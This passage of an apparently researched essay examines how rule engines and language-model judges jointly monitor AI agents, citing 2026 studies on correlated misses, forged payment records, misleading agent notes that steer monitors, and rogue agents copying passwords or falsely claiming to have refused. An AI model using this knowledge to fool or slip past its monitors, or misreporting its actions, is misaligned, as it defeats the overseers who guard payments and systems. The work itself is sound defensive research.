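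When choosing three aspects, the better rule picked evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three would have worked just as well. For GPT-5-mini, these three did as well as all ten human judgements. An operator could similarly always send certain actions, such as changes to a supplier's bank details, to a person, even when the monitors agree.

However, the better rule never chose ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so it contributed almost no variation. Tan and colleagues recommend "protecting" such aspects, so that a person always judges them. This added one question per paper and changed the average error by at most 0.0071. They also recommend full human review of a random sample, since the AI's errors can otherwise go unexamined.

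The study is only indirect evidence about monitors. It selected parts of a paper rather than whole cases, and it used predicted disagreement between a model and a person rather than observed disagreement between two monitors. A language model also extracted the "human" judgements from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered a question in the experiment. The study found that the size of a disagreement is a poor measure of how much a person's answer would help, and this is the finding that carries over to monitors.

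### Retraining on reviewed splits

An operator will want to use reviews to correct the monitors as well as to judge individual actions. If only the learned monitor flagged a risky action, the operator can write a rule for it. If only the rules flagged it, the operator can add it to the learned monitor's training data. Each correction removes a mistake but also makes the two monitors more alike.

In the earlier example, the monitors split on 42 of 100 risky actions, both flag 54 and both miss 4. Suppose the new rules and the retraining fix all 42 and change nothing else. Both monitors now flag the same 96 actions and miss the same four. The rules' miss rate has fallen from 40% to 4% and the learned monitor's from 10% to 4%. This is a real improvement, since the system now blocks 42 actions that used to depend on a reviewer. But no risky action produces a split any more, and the four joint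 misses remain. Someone who assumed independence and multiplied the new miss rates would expect 0.16 joint misses per 100 risky actions, when the true number is 25 times as high. (The reviewed splits are also a biased sample, so error rates calculated from them would mislead as well.)

Shared labels don't have to lead to this. In co-training theory, independence is a property of the inputs, or "views", so two monitors that read independent inputs stay independent whatever labels they learned from. The problem arises when a correction makes one monitor read the same input as the other. A rule that searches emails for the phrase "new bank details" reads the same text as the learned monitor, and a fraudster who writes a bland email without that phrase may get past both. The rule suggested earlier, which flags any change to a stored account number, avoids that overlap.

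There is some evidence that using a person's labels makes the loop safer than letting the monitors teach each other. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) built text-classification problems in which they could vary the correlation between the two views. Existing methods that learned from unlabelled text were not robust across the whole range. A method that also asked a person for labels outperformed them, and the experiments suggested that asking for labels had compensated for the correlation. That result concerns classification accuracy, and the split rate can still fall for the wrong reason.

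A reviewer's mistake does more damage when it is also used to update the monitors. Suppose the finance manager's message approving a late fee is forged, and the reviewer accepts it. The payment goes out. If the operator then adds an exception to the rules for fees with a manager's message, and trains the learned monitor to pass them, the next forgery of that kind will not produce a split. Keeping some reviewed splits out of both updates, and running an older copy of the learned monitor alongside the new one, would preserve some of the disagreement but require more reviews.

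## Measurements of rule engines and language-model judges on agent actions

Evidence from programs and committees applies to monitors only by analogy, but several papers from 2026 ran written rules and a learned monitor on the same agent actions. Most report each monitor's totals rather than the overlap between the two monitors, though the totals often narrow the overlap to a few possibilities.

### 170 rules and a DeepSeek judge

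*AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A warning lets the action run, while a review holds it for a person. The monitor's core is a set of 170 rules that look for patterns such as a forced delete of a whole folder tree. Yang compared the rules with a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3, using a short prompt that asked for one of the same four verdicts. A hybrid of the two accepted every block from the rules and otherwise took the stricter verdict.

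The larger of the two test sets has 630 scenarios, mostly commands for software development and server administration. Of these, 344 are labeled dangerous, 98 are labeled moderate risks that deserve a warning, and 188 are labeled harmless. A miss is a dangerous action that the monitor allows or only warns about. A false alarm is any verdict except "allow" on a harmless action.

| | Rules | Judge | Stricter of the two |
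|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed, of 344 | 6.4% (22) | 1.7% (6) | 0.3% (1) |
| Harmless actions flagged, of 188 | 2.1% (4) | 3.2% (6) | 4.8% (9) |

Yang reports only percentages, so the counts in brackets are inferred as the only whole numbers that fit. If the judge answered the same way alone and in the hybrid, it flagged 21 of the 22 dangerous actions that the rules passed, and the rules flagged five of the six that the judge passed. The formula for splits gives 26 disagreements on dangerous actions and eight on harmless ones.

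One joint miss is too few to show whether the rules' misses and the judge's misses are independent. If they were, we would expect about 0.4 joint misses, and at least one would occur about a third of the time. On the smaller set of 300 scenarios, the rates are consistent with seven misses by the rules, three by the judge and again one by both. That gives two joint misses across the two sets, compared with about 0.5 expected under independence. This hints that the misses are not fully independent, but independent misses would still produce two or more joint misses about one time in ten.

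The rules also had an advantage on the larger set. When a scenario exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test, and Yang acknowledges that the result is not a test on unseen cases. The 22 misses are those that remained after these additions, and nobody knows how many of the patched gaps the judge would have caught.

The judge's figures are no more stable. In June, Yang (2026) reported in a second paper titled *AgentTrust* that a DeepSeek judge missed 28 of the dangerous actions in the same set (8.1%), instead of six. With that many misses, both monitors would miss nearly two of the same actions on average, even if their errors were independent. The May paper also tested the DeepSeek model inside NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit designed for chatbots, with a different prompt. That version missed no dangerous actions but flagged 98% of the harmless ones, so the two monitors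 would have disagreed on nearly every harmless action.

The two monitors disagreed on 34 clearly dangerous or clearly harmless actions, of which 26 were dangerous, a yield of 76%. But more than half of the test set is dangerous. If one action in a hundred were dangerous and the monitors' rates stayed the same, the yield would be just under 2%. At one in a thousand, it would be about 0.2%, while about 15% of the actions that both monitors flagged would still be dangerous. The 15% estimate is based on only one harmless action that both monitors flagged.

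### What the rules and the judge disagreed about

Yang examined nine errors that the rules made on the smaller set. Three involved software packages with slightly misspelled names, a trick for getting people to install a malicious copy. The rules can't recognise these without a list of genuine package names. Four involved commands hidden under several layers of encoding, and the system decoded only the outermost layer. The last two depended on context, such as an upload that is safe or harmful depending on which file it sends.

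When Yang switched off the step that decodes disguised commands, the rules' misses on the larger set rose from 22 to 54. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 293 of the 344 dangerous actions but raised no false alarms. Miss rates therefore vary widely among rule-based monitors, and one rule set's miss rate is a poor guide to another's.

In the other direction, the judge objected to routine deployment commands that the rules correctly allowed. One command copied files to a staging server, where a team tries out a release before customers see it. Another changed settings in a part of a server cluster that wasn't in production. Yang attributes these false alarms to missing context, since the judge wasn't told the project's policies or which machines were for testing. Like the late-fee splits, these disagreements would keep recurring, so adding a list of test servers to the judge's prompt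 would probably save more time than reviewing them.

The moderate risks seem to have caused even more disagreement. On the larger set, adding the judge lowered the share of exactly correct verdicts from 95.4% to 90.5%, or 31 fewer scenarios. Dangerous actions are nearly twice as numerous as harmless ones on this set, which contradicts Yang's explanation that the drop occurred because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones. Only five more harmless actions got a wrong verdict, and the hybrid could not undo a correct block. At least 26 of the losses must therefore be moderate risks, where the rules correctly warned and the judge gave a stricter verdict.

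An operator who reviewed every action that only the judge would stop would see at least 26 moderate-risk actions alongside the 21 dangerous ones. Reviewing them may be worthwhile, since a company might want a person to look at some moderate risks. But a yield that counts only dangerous and harmless actions leaves out a large part of the reviewer's work.

On the smaller set, Yang also piloted consulting the judge only when the rules returned a warning or a review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the added false alarms, or roughly five of the six recovered actions with three extra false alarms instead of nine. Most of the actions that the rules "missed" must therefore have matched some pattern and drawn a warning. This arrangement can't catch a dangerous action that matches no pattern, because the rules allow it and the judge is never consulted.

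### What rules can and cannot decide

In the June paper, Yang argues that this last group will always exist. Yang distinguishes lexical threats, which contain a telltale string, from semantic threats, which look the same as harmless actions. For example, the command `kubectl get secret` reads stored credentials from a server cluster. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief could both type it, so no pattern can flag the thief without also flagging the engineer.

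Yang tested the idea on 189 new actions that had not been used to write the rules. A second person relabelled them without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well. The existing rules gave the exact verdict on 48% of these actions, compared with 95% on the larger of the older sets. Yang then used separate development scenarios to write extra rules for cloud services, and these raised the figure to 56%. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reached 85%.

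| Category | Original rules | With extra rules | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build and deployment systems | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Package installation | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring tools | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |

The extra rules improved results for network traffic and build systems, both of which Yang classes as semantic, but not for the last three categories. Yang takes the lack of improvement in those three as proof that rules cannot, by construction, catch semantic threats, which is too strong given the gains in the other two. The argument about identical commands also applies to the judge, because a model that reads only the command can't distinguish the engineer from the thief either. Opus probably did well because most of the test cases contained some clue, such as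 an odd destination, that nobody had turned into a rule. When the text is identical, the monitor needs outside information, such as whether the engineer has an open repair ticket, which a rule can look up as well as a model can.

The new set also shows how disagreements change when an agent's work changes. The published rates fit 87 dangerous and 58 harmless actions. The rules missed 46 of the dangerous actions and Opus missed four, while the rules falsely flagged 13 of the harmless actions and Opus flagged one. Depending on how these errors overlap, the two disagree on 42 to 50 of the dangerous actions and 12 to 14 of the harmless ones. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, between 2% and 3% of disagreements would involve a dangerous action.

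On the 630 older scenarios, the same pair would have disagreed on at most seven of the 188 harmless actions (4%), compared with at least 21% here. A jump in the disagreement rate may therefore be a useful warning that the agent has moved into work the rules were not written for, even if most of the disagreements are over harmless actions.

Yang's June design lets the judge make a verdict stricter, but only if the judge's stated confidence is above a threshold. On the 630 scenarios, the rules alone missed 21 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone missed 27. With Sonnet as the judge, the combined design missed three and raised four false alarms, as many as the rules alone. Each monitor therefore caught most of what the other missed. Both missed at most three of the same actions, which is not far from the 1.6 expected if their misses were independent. However, Yang set the thresholds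 by hand and reports the best result for each test set.

The paper also gives some direct evidence that disagreement marks errors. One component stores a judge's past verdicts as examples for later cases. In a test on 98 semantic actions, 70% of the stored verdicts were correct. Yang then kept only the verdicts that a second judge agreed with. These were 62% of the total, and 97% of them were correct. By subtraction, only about a quarter of the disputed verdicts were correct. This is a strong result for a small test, but both judges were language models choosing among four verdicts, so a dispute could be over whether to warn or to block.

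### When a split is a sign of safety

If a rule set raises many false alarms, a disagreement between the monitors can mean the opposite of what it otherwise would. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on trajectories, each the complete record of an agent's steps on one coding task. Language models generated the trajectories from 127 incident patterns, some of which team members had seen in real deployments. The main test uses 108 trajectories in which the agent goes wrong at a known step, for example by copying passwords to an outside server, and 108 in which it does its task faithfully.

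One monitor checked each step against 847 patterns drawn from standard security rule sets. Another used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether the step was safe. A third, the cascade, used the pattern check when it classified a step as safe or unsafe with confidence, and sent the uncertain steps, about a quarter, to the model. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

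| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged, of 108 | Faithful runs flagged, of 108 | Rogue runs flagged within three steps of going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 93 | 84 | 21 |
| Model | 103 | 6 | 92 |
| Cascade | 82 | 48 | 33 |

The patterns and the model must have disagreed on 78 to 90 of the faithful runs but on only 10 to 20 of the rogue ones. Both flagged nearly all the rogue runs. A reviewer who checked the runs where they disagreed would find a rogue run 10% to 20% of the time, compared with 50% for runs picked at random. These verdicts are on whole runs, and the results could differ for disagreements on single steps.

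The timing figures suggest they would be worse. On average, the patterns fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, usually on ordinary code that happened to match. Counting such a run as "caught" is generous, because a reviewer would see a harmless step and approve it, and the agent would continue to the harmful one. Only 21 of the patterns' 93 detections came at or soon after the point where the agent went wrong, which is about what random timing would give.

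The cascade missed 26 rogue runs, more than either the patterns or the model missed alone. The model never examined steps that the patterns passed with high confidence, and it could clear steps that they flagged with lower confidence. An operator who saves money by running the model only on uncertain cases can therefore get a worse detector than the patterns alone.

On a second set of 1,278 trajectories, the model produced more false alarms than the patterns, reversing the earlier result. It flagged 36.4% of the faithful runs, while the patterns flagged 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that these runs came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made the faithful ones artificially easy for the patterns and artificially hard for the model. An operator who tests the monitors on examples like those used to develop the rules could therefore expect the model to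 cause most disagreements over harmless runs, then find in deployment that the rules cause most of them.

### Dangerous plans that both monitors allowed

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, give a clearer view of joint misses. Their monitor checks a plan of several tool calls before any of them runs. It applies nine rules, searches each call for things like passwords and sensitive file paths, and calculates a learned risk score. The score comes from logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which uses nine features such as the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible.

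In a test on 128 synthetic plans, 103 of them dangerous, the system allowed six dangerous plans. It asks the user to confirm any plan with a high risk score, even if no rule fires, so all six must have had low scores. Used alone, the score caught 39 of the 103 dangerous plans. If its misses were unrelated to the rules' misses, it should have caught about two of the six, and the chance of catching none would be about one in twenty.

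The results by category suggest that all six were multi-step escalations, in which each plan looks acceptable on its own but not alongside earlier ones. For instance, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and two turns later sends the summary to an outside address. The rules and the score were each applied to one plan at a time, so neither could detect this kind of pattern. In a separate test on 120 sessions, Hossain and colleagues added a memory of which sensitive items the agent had seen, which permissions it had used, how much it had spent and how often the system had blocked it. With this memory, the monitor detected all 95 critical turns, up from none, and raised no false alarms on 25 legitimate sessions. Hossain and colleagues wrote the sessions themselves, so the perfect score probably overstates the monitor's accuracy, but the improvement came from giving the monitor more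 information rather than from adding another monitor.

The same thing happened with AgentHarm, a public benchmark that pairs harmful requests with benign ones needing the same tools. Hossain and colleagues passed on the tools but not the text of the request. The rules alone and the full system got identical scores, allowing 52 of 176 harmful cases and flagging about 120 of 176 benign ones. Both lacked the request text, and monitors that lack the same information can agree even when their methods differ.

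NEXUS is an imperfect example of two different monitors because its learned score summarizes the same plan fields that the rules check. Its tables are also inconsistent in places. In one, the rules alone catch as many dangerous plans as the full system, but in another they miss most of the plans that touch sensitive data. The six joint misses are errors of the full system, so they don't depend on which table is right.

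### Other ways to settle a split

Few of these systems simply refer a disagreement to a person. The most common method is a mechanical override, in which a rejection by the rules stands whatever the model's verdict. The May version of AgentTrust never sends the judge an action that the rules block, and NEXUS blocks any plan with two or more critical violations regardless of its risk score. The override protects against text written to mislead the model, such as the forged late-fee approval.

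An override also makes the rules' false alarms final. On the 189 new actions, the rules flagged 22% of the harmless ones, and Yang found that a hybrid built on the rules was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 85% for the judge alone. Yang's remedy is to give the judge's verdict priority whenever the traffic is unlike what the rules were written for. However, this removes the rules' protection in situations nobody planned for, and the operator has to recognise those situations first. Sending actions that only the rules reject to a person would be slower but would avoid both problems.

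NEXUS, a second method, learns part of the decision about whether to run an action, ask the user or refuse. If a plan has exactly one critical violation, NEXUS blocks it when the learned score is high and asks the user when the score is low. This is close to a policy of blocking actions that both monitors flag and reviewing those that only one flags. In a test on 128 plans, the score changed the decision on 35 from "ask" to "block", and all 35 should have been blocked.

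The results were poorer on 200 plans that Hossain and colleagues designed to avoid the rules' vocabulary. NEXUS flagged 16 of the 35 harmless plans and asked the user about 13 of them. It allowed either 23 or 35 of the 165 dangerous plans, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model used as a judge, was better at telling dangerous plans from harmless ones. But it chose the right response (allow, block, ask or revise) only 55.5% of the time, so deciding when to ask seems to be harder than detecting danger.

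A third method relies on the judge's own confidence. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 2,500 long interactions between simulated users and agents, averaging 14.7 turns. Its labels combine mechanical evidence, such as which tools ran and whether an approval was still valid, with the verdicts of language-model judges. A person reviews the case when a judge's confidence falls below a threshold. This review helps label data after the event rather than stopping an action, but an operator could use the same trigger.

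Low confidence and disagreement flag different cases. A judge can be wrong with high confidence, for example when an agent says it refused a request after carrying it out. A low-confidence trigger would miss that case, but comparing the judge's verdict with the log of executed tools would reveal it. A judge may also give a low-confidence verdict on an action that no rule covers, and then its confidence is the only signal. Using both triggers together is possible but would make the review queue longer.

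None of these five papers measured the yield of having a person review splits. In AgentTrust and NEXUS, "review" and "confirm" are outputs that a program compared with an expected label, and no person responded to them. The closest test is by Felicia and colleagues, who had three security engineers read 100 rogue trajectories one step at a time and flag the first step that looked suspicious. The engineers' consensus fell within three steps of the point where the agent went wrong in 92% of the runs they flagged. But every trajectory was rogue, and a person reviewing splits would mostly see harmless actions. The test did not measure how often the engineers would have stopped harmless actions, or how closely they would still be reading after the first few hundred.

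## Shared blind spots among learned monitors, and what a rule engine adds

Rules leave gaps that a second language model might fill, and adding another company's model is usually less work than writing more rules. How much the second model helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Students who wrote the missile program separately often made the same mistakes, and language models from different companies often do too.

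### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

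Models matched more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. The regression for Helm predicts a match rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Accuracy may matter partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models are especially likely to choose them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

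The 60% is not a joint-miss rate, because two monitors that are both wrong always give the same verdict. An operator needs to know how often both are wrong in the first place. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two by splitting shared failure into a product. One factor is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The other is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. For monitors the second factor is always 1, and for risky actions the first is

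share of missed actions that both monitors miss = m12 / (m1 + m2 − m12)

The monitors disagree on a risky action when only one of them misses it. In the earlier example, if their misses are conditionally independent, at least one monitor misses 46 of the 100 risky actions, and both miss four of those 46, or 9%. If the rules instead miss everything the learned monitor misses, both miss 10 of the 40 missed actions, or 25%.

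Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models are both right on most questions, so they agree often even if their errors are unrelated. With only two possible answers, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would both be right or both be wrong. If the two monitors in the example are independent, they agree on 58 of the 100 risky actions, which gives a similarity of zero. If their misses overlap completely, they agree on 70, which gives a similarity of 0.29.

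Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when different companies had developed them. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend. An operator who pairs the two best models available as monitors may therefore get two low miss rates but more shared misses than those rates suggest.

A learned monitor may also favor an agent that makes similar errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. The study shows only a correlation and used exam questions,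 but it is a reason to avoid monitoring an agent with its own model or a close relative. A rule that compares account numbers gives the same verdict whichever model proposed the payment.

### How little a change of provider buys

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They tested 38 models from 20 providers, including some from 2026, and measured how differently each pair writes by compressing the two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts. Responses with a shared structure take up less space when compressed together. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the result that length and character frequencies could explain.

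Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the average correlation was only −0.22. Tieman and Markou also chose groups of five models to be as different as possible. The majority in these groups was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for groups of similar accuracy. They think the gain is small partly because current models are not very diverse. When they required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered and were right about as often on the rest. For an operator who sends disagreements to a person, that would mean more reviews without more reliable agreement.

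Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then

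effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On three other tasks, the equivalent number was between 2.0 and 2.5, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, estimated it at about 2.6 for 21 judge configurations. By the same formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

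All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. On the other 22 of the 51 items, they did not all give the same wrong answer. Monitors with only two verdicts would have been unanimous on those items too, because only one verdict would be wrong.

Such a correlation would make split verdicts less common. Suppose that two learned monitors each miss 10% of risky actions. If their misses are independent, then out of every 100 risky actions, they both miss 1 and split on 18. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, they both miss about 4.5 and split on about 11. The true correlation for agent actions could be quite different. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

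### Why low agreement can mislead

These results don't mean that the best second monitor is the one that agrees least with the first. Suppose the operator in the earlier example of 100,000 actions replaces the rules with a coin toss that flags half of all actions, so its errors are independent of the learned monitor's. The coin and the learned monitor disagree on 50 of the 100 risky actions, compared with 42 when the operator uses the rules, and they both miss only five, compared with four. But they also disagree on 49,950 harmless actions. Only 0.1% of the disagreements therefore involve risky actions, the same yield the reviewer would get by picking actions at random.

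Real monitors can have a milder form of this problem. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that weak monitors disagree largely because they make different mistakes, so low agreement doesn't prove that their diversity is useful. A better test of a second monitor is to count the risky actions it flags that the first one missed, and the harmless actions it flags.

### Twelve monitors on three sources

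Monitors can also fail together because they read the same information. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) separated this cause from similarity between models, using synthetic payments by an accounts-payable agent. Three sources could confirm each payment: the invoice email, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, and the vendor's web portal.

Four small models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, each checked payments against each of three sources, making twelve monitors. Every monitor received the request, the payment details, the agent's note justifying the payment, and one source. Zanolini attacked the monitors by falsifying a source or adding misleading text to a source or the agent's note. Some attacks aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved (a miss), and others to get a correct payment refused (a false alarm).

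After a pilot, Zanolini set the hypotheses and the criteria for passing them, then ran a second test with new payments and attacks, which produced 111,752 verdicts. Each attack appeared on 40 payments, and a monitor counted as fooled by an attack if it was wrong on at least half of them.

Whenever an attack fooled a group of monitors into passing frauds, all the monitors in the group read the same source. On 99.9% of the 3,120 fraudulent payments, either no monitor was wrong or all the monitors that were wrong shared a single source. Belonging to the same model family did not make two monitors more likely to miss the same fraud.

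Zanolini found the same pattern in stronger models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) in a further test that was not part of the fixed plan. Each model passed the fraud when it read a source that showed the attacker's account number and flagged it when it read a different source. A model can't detect a false record by comparing the payment with that record alone, so three different models reading the false source would all have passed the fraud. Three copies of one model would have disagreed if each had read a different source.

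A false claim in a source was less effective than a false record. In the pilot, a false notice that the supplier's account had changed misled the small models that read it between 1% and 48% of the time, depending on the model. The three strongest models never passed a fraud because of the notice.

### False alarms follow the model

False alarms spread much more widely, because all twelve monitors read the agent's note. The most widespread attacks each made eight to ten monitors, drawn from all three sources, flag correct payments. Zanolini tested 38 misleading notes, each written for one or two of the model families. All 38 made the Ministral monitors flag at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen had this effect on the Qwen monitors, nine on Llama and none on Gemma.

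The models differed mainly in how readily they obeyed instructions in their data. Size didn't predict this. Gemma was the smallest of the four, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 45% of the correct payments that came with notes containing such instructions. Opus and Astra ignored these notes. Argon did too, except when a false security notice in the vendor's portal made it flag a correct payment. When Zanolini hid the agent's note from the small monitors, attacks through the note could no longer mislead them, and false alarms fell almost to their normal level.

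An operator could therefore leave the agent's explanation out of what the learned monitor reads. If the monitor needs to know about an approved late fee, the finance manager's original message would be a safer source than the agent's account of it. A forged message could still mislead monitors, but only those that read the mailbox.

### Counting sources instead of votes

The two patterns explain why voting works badly for these monitors. A false source can lead all four monitors that read it to approve an incorrect payment, so a simple vote needs at least five approvals to be safe. But a misleading note can leave only two or three monitors approving a correct payment. Zanolini compared several voting rules with one that allows a payment if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources.

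| Condition for running a payment | Correct payments blocked | Frauds let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| At least five of twelve approve | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| At least seven of twelve approve | 57.1% | 0% |
| All twelve approve | 99.3% | 0% |

Zanolini chose the weights and thresholds on half of the attacks and measured the results on the other half. The last row shows the policy of blocking an action if any monitor flags it. Nearly all the correct payments in the test were made under some kind of attack, so these rates are a poor guide to an ordinary working day. Without an attack, each small monitor flagged at most three of 20 correct payments, and the rules would differ much less.

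The few unsafe approvals under the two-source rule occurred when one source was false and a monitor on another source made a stray mistake. Requiring two approvals even after excluding the monitors on any one source eliminated these unsafe approvals, but raised the share of correct payments blocked to 13.2%.

### What the rule engine changed

One attack defeated every way of combining the twelve monitors' verdicts. A misleading note made ten of them flag correct payments. Only two, one Qwen and one Gemma, still approved the payments, and both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud while the other ten flag it. The verdicts would then be identical, so a rule based only on verdicts must either block the correct payment or let the fraud through.

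Zanolini states the general condition in terms of sets. Let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that one attack can fool into passing a fraud, and R any set that one attack can fool into flagging a correct payment. A rule that blocks every fraud and runs every correct payment exists only if

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and R

The condition requires that no A and R together include every monitor. Zanolini predicted that the twelve monitors would meet it, but reports as a negative result that they did not.

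The plan also included a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record. It doesn't interpret text, so misleading text can't influence its decision. Under the attack that had defeated the other twelve monitors, the engine and the two invoice readers approved the correct payments, so the approvals again came from two sources. With the engine added, the condition held for every attack in the test, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

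The engine's contribution depends on how the operator uses its verdict. In a majority vote, it has one of thirteen votes, and the models swayed by the note can outvote it. The two-source rule needs only one other approval, from a monitor with a different source.

A rule engine is also better at exact comparison, which it does without needing a prompt. Under Zanolini's first prompt, the Llama monitor that read the vendor record approved six of 20 simple frauds and reported that the amounts matched. After Zanolini told the models to compare the payment field by field, none of them approved any of the 20.

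False records are the exception. In the earlier example, where a thief changed the vendor database, replacing a model with a rule engine, or a rule engine with a model, would not have helped. But a monitor that read the supplier's portal could have produced a disagreement.

### A pair of monitors can't settle its own splits

Suppose an operator has only two monitors, a model that reads the invoice and a rule engine that reads the vendor record. Zanolini's condition then implies that each kind of disagreement between them could be explained by either a fraudulent payment or a correct one.

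| Verdicts | If the payment is a fraud | If the payment is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rule engine flags | A false invoice misled the model | The vendor record is wrong or out of date |
| Only the model flags | A false vendor record misled the engine | Misleading text or excess caution affected the model |
| Both pass | Both sources are false | Neither monitor is wrong |

If an attacker could have caused a split either by falsifying the vendor record or by misleading the model, no automatic rule can handle both cases correctly. Always following the engine fails in the first case, and always following the model fails in the second. This is a stronger argument for sending splits to a person than the yields are, because it doesn't depend on how many splits turn out to be risky. But a person who looks only at the invoice and the vendor record faces the same ambiguity. The reviewer needs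 a third source, such as the supplier's portal or a call to a phone number the company already had.

A third monitor that uses a third source may resolve the disagreement automatically, depending on whether it is a model or a rule engine. Zanolini considers two groups of three monitors, in which an attacker can either falsify one source or write one misleading note. One model and two rule engines are enough, because any single attack on a correct payment leaves two monitors approving it from different sources. Two models and one engine are not enough, because a note could cause both models to flag a correct payment. Only the engine would then approve it, and the same votes would appear if someone had falsified the engine's record so that it approved a fraud.

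Misses and false alarms also create different amounts of work for the reviewer. An attacker has to falsify a source to cause a miss, but a compromised agent can cause false alarms just by writing notes. If DeepSeek-V3.2 checked 1,000 correct payments with notes like those in the study, a false-alarm rate of 45% would produce about 450 disagreements with a rule engine that passed them all. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 15 hours, and a real fraud would be easier to overlook among them. A sudden rise in payments that only the model flags could therefore mean that someone is manipulating the model.

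Some false alarms are still worth reviewing. Opus flagged 30% of correct payments when the invoice email contained a line that looked like a sign of tampering, even though it reported that every field matched. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek flagged none of them. Zanolini counts these flags as errors because the payments were correct, but many finance departments would want to know that someone might have altered an invoice. Only Opus reasoned at length about these payments, so the difference may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the model.

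### Actions with no record to compare

Zanolini made the study's sources independent, and each contained everything needed to check a payment. Real sources may be less independent. If the supplier's portal and the company's vendor record both take the account number from one database, they count as a single source. Zanolini also used small groups of monitors and tested only one kind of task. A more persuasive attacker might get monitors on different sources to pass the same fraud, which would make the two-source rule unsafe.

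Zanolini also assumed that the request behind each payment was legitimate. A second payment of the same invoice, or a payment to a supplier that the company has stopped using, could match all three sources and still be wrong. No monitor in the study checked for such errors.

Zanolini concedes that payments like these may not need language models. If all three sources were structured records, three rule engines could do the job. In practice, an invoice arrives as an email and a portal is a web page, so something has to read them before an engine can compare the amounts. A message, a contract clause or a change to a program may have no fields to compare. The false police tip was one such case, since no database could show what the agent had or hadn't witnessed. For such actions, correct monitors may reasonably disagree, and Zanolini did not measure how often monitors fail together.

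## Records from systems that already act on disagreement

For decades, some systems have compared two checkers and acted on a mismatch. Knight and Leveson describe two examples. A mismatch automatically disconnects the slat and flap control on the Airbus A310 and turns railway signals red in Gothenburg. The A310's crew can still fly and land safely, and a red signal only delays railway passengers.

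Both responses work because stopping is safe and causes little disruption. Pausing an agent before it pays an invoice also does little harm, but stopping it halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. Knight and Leveson also cite a report that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had shared faults, which a comparison can miss.

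### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast-cancer screening has much better records, because cancer registries list later diagnoses regardless of the screening decision. In many European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If they disagree, they discuss the case or a third reader settles it, a step known as arbitration. The programme then either recalls the woman for further tests or tells her that her result is normal.

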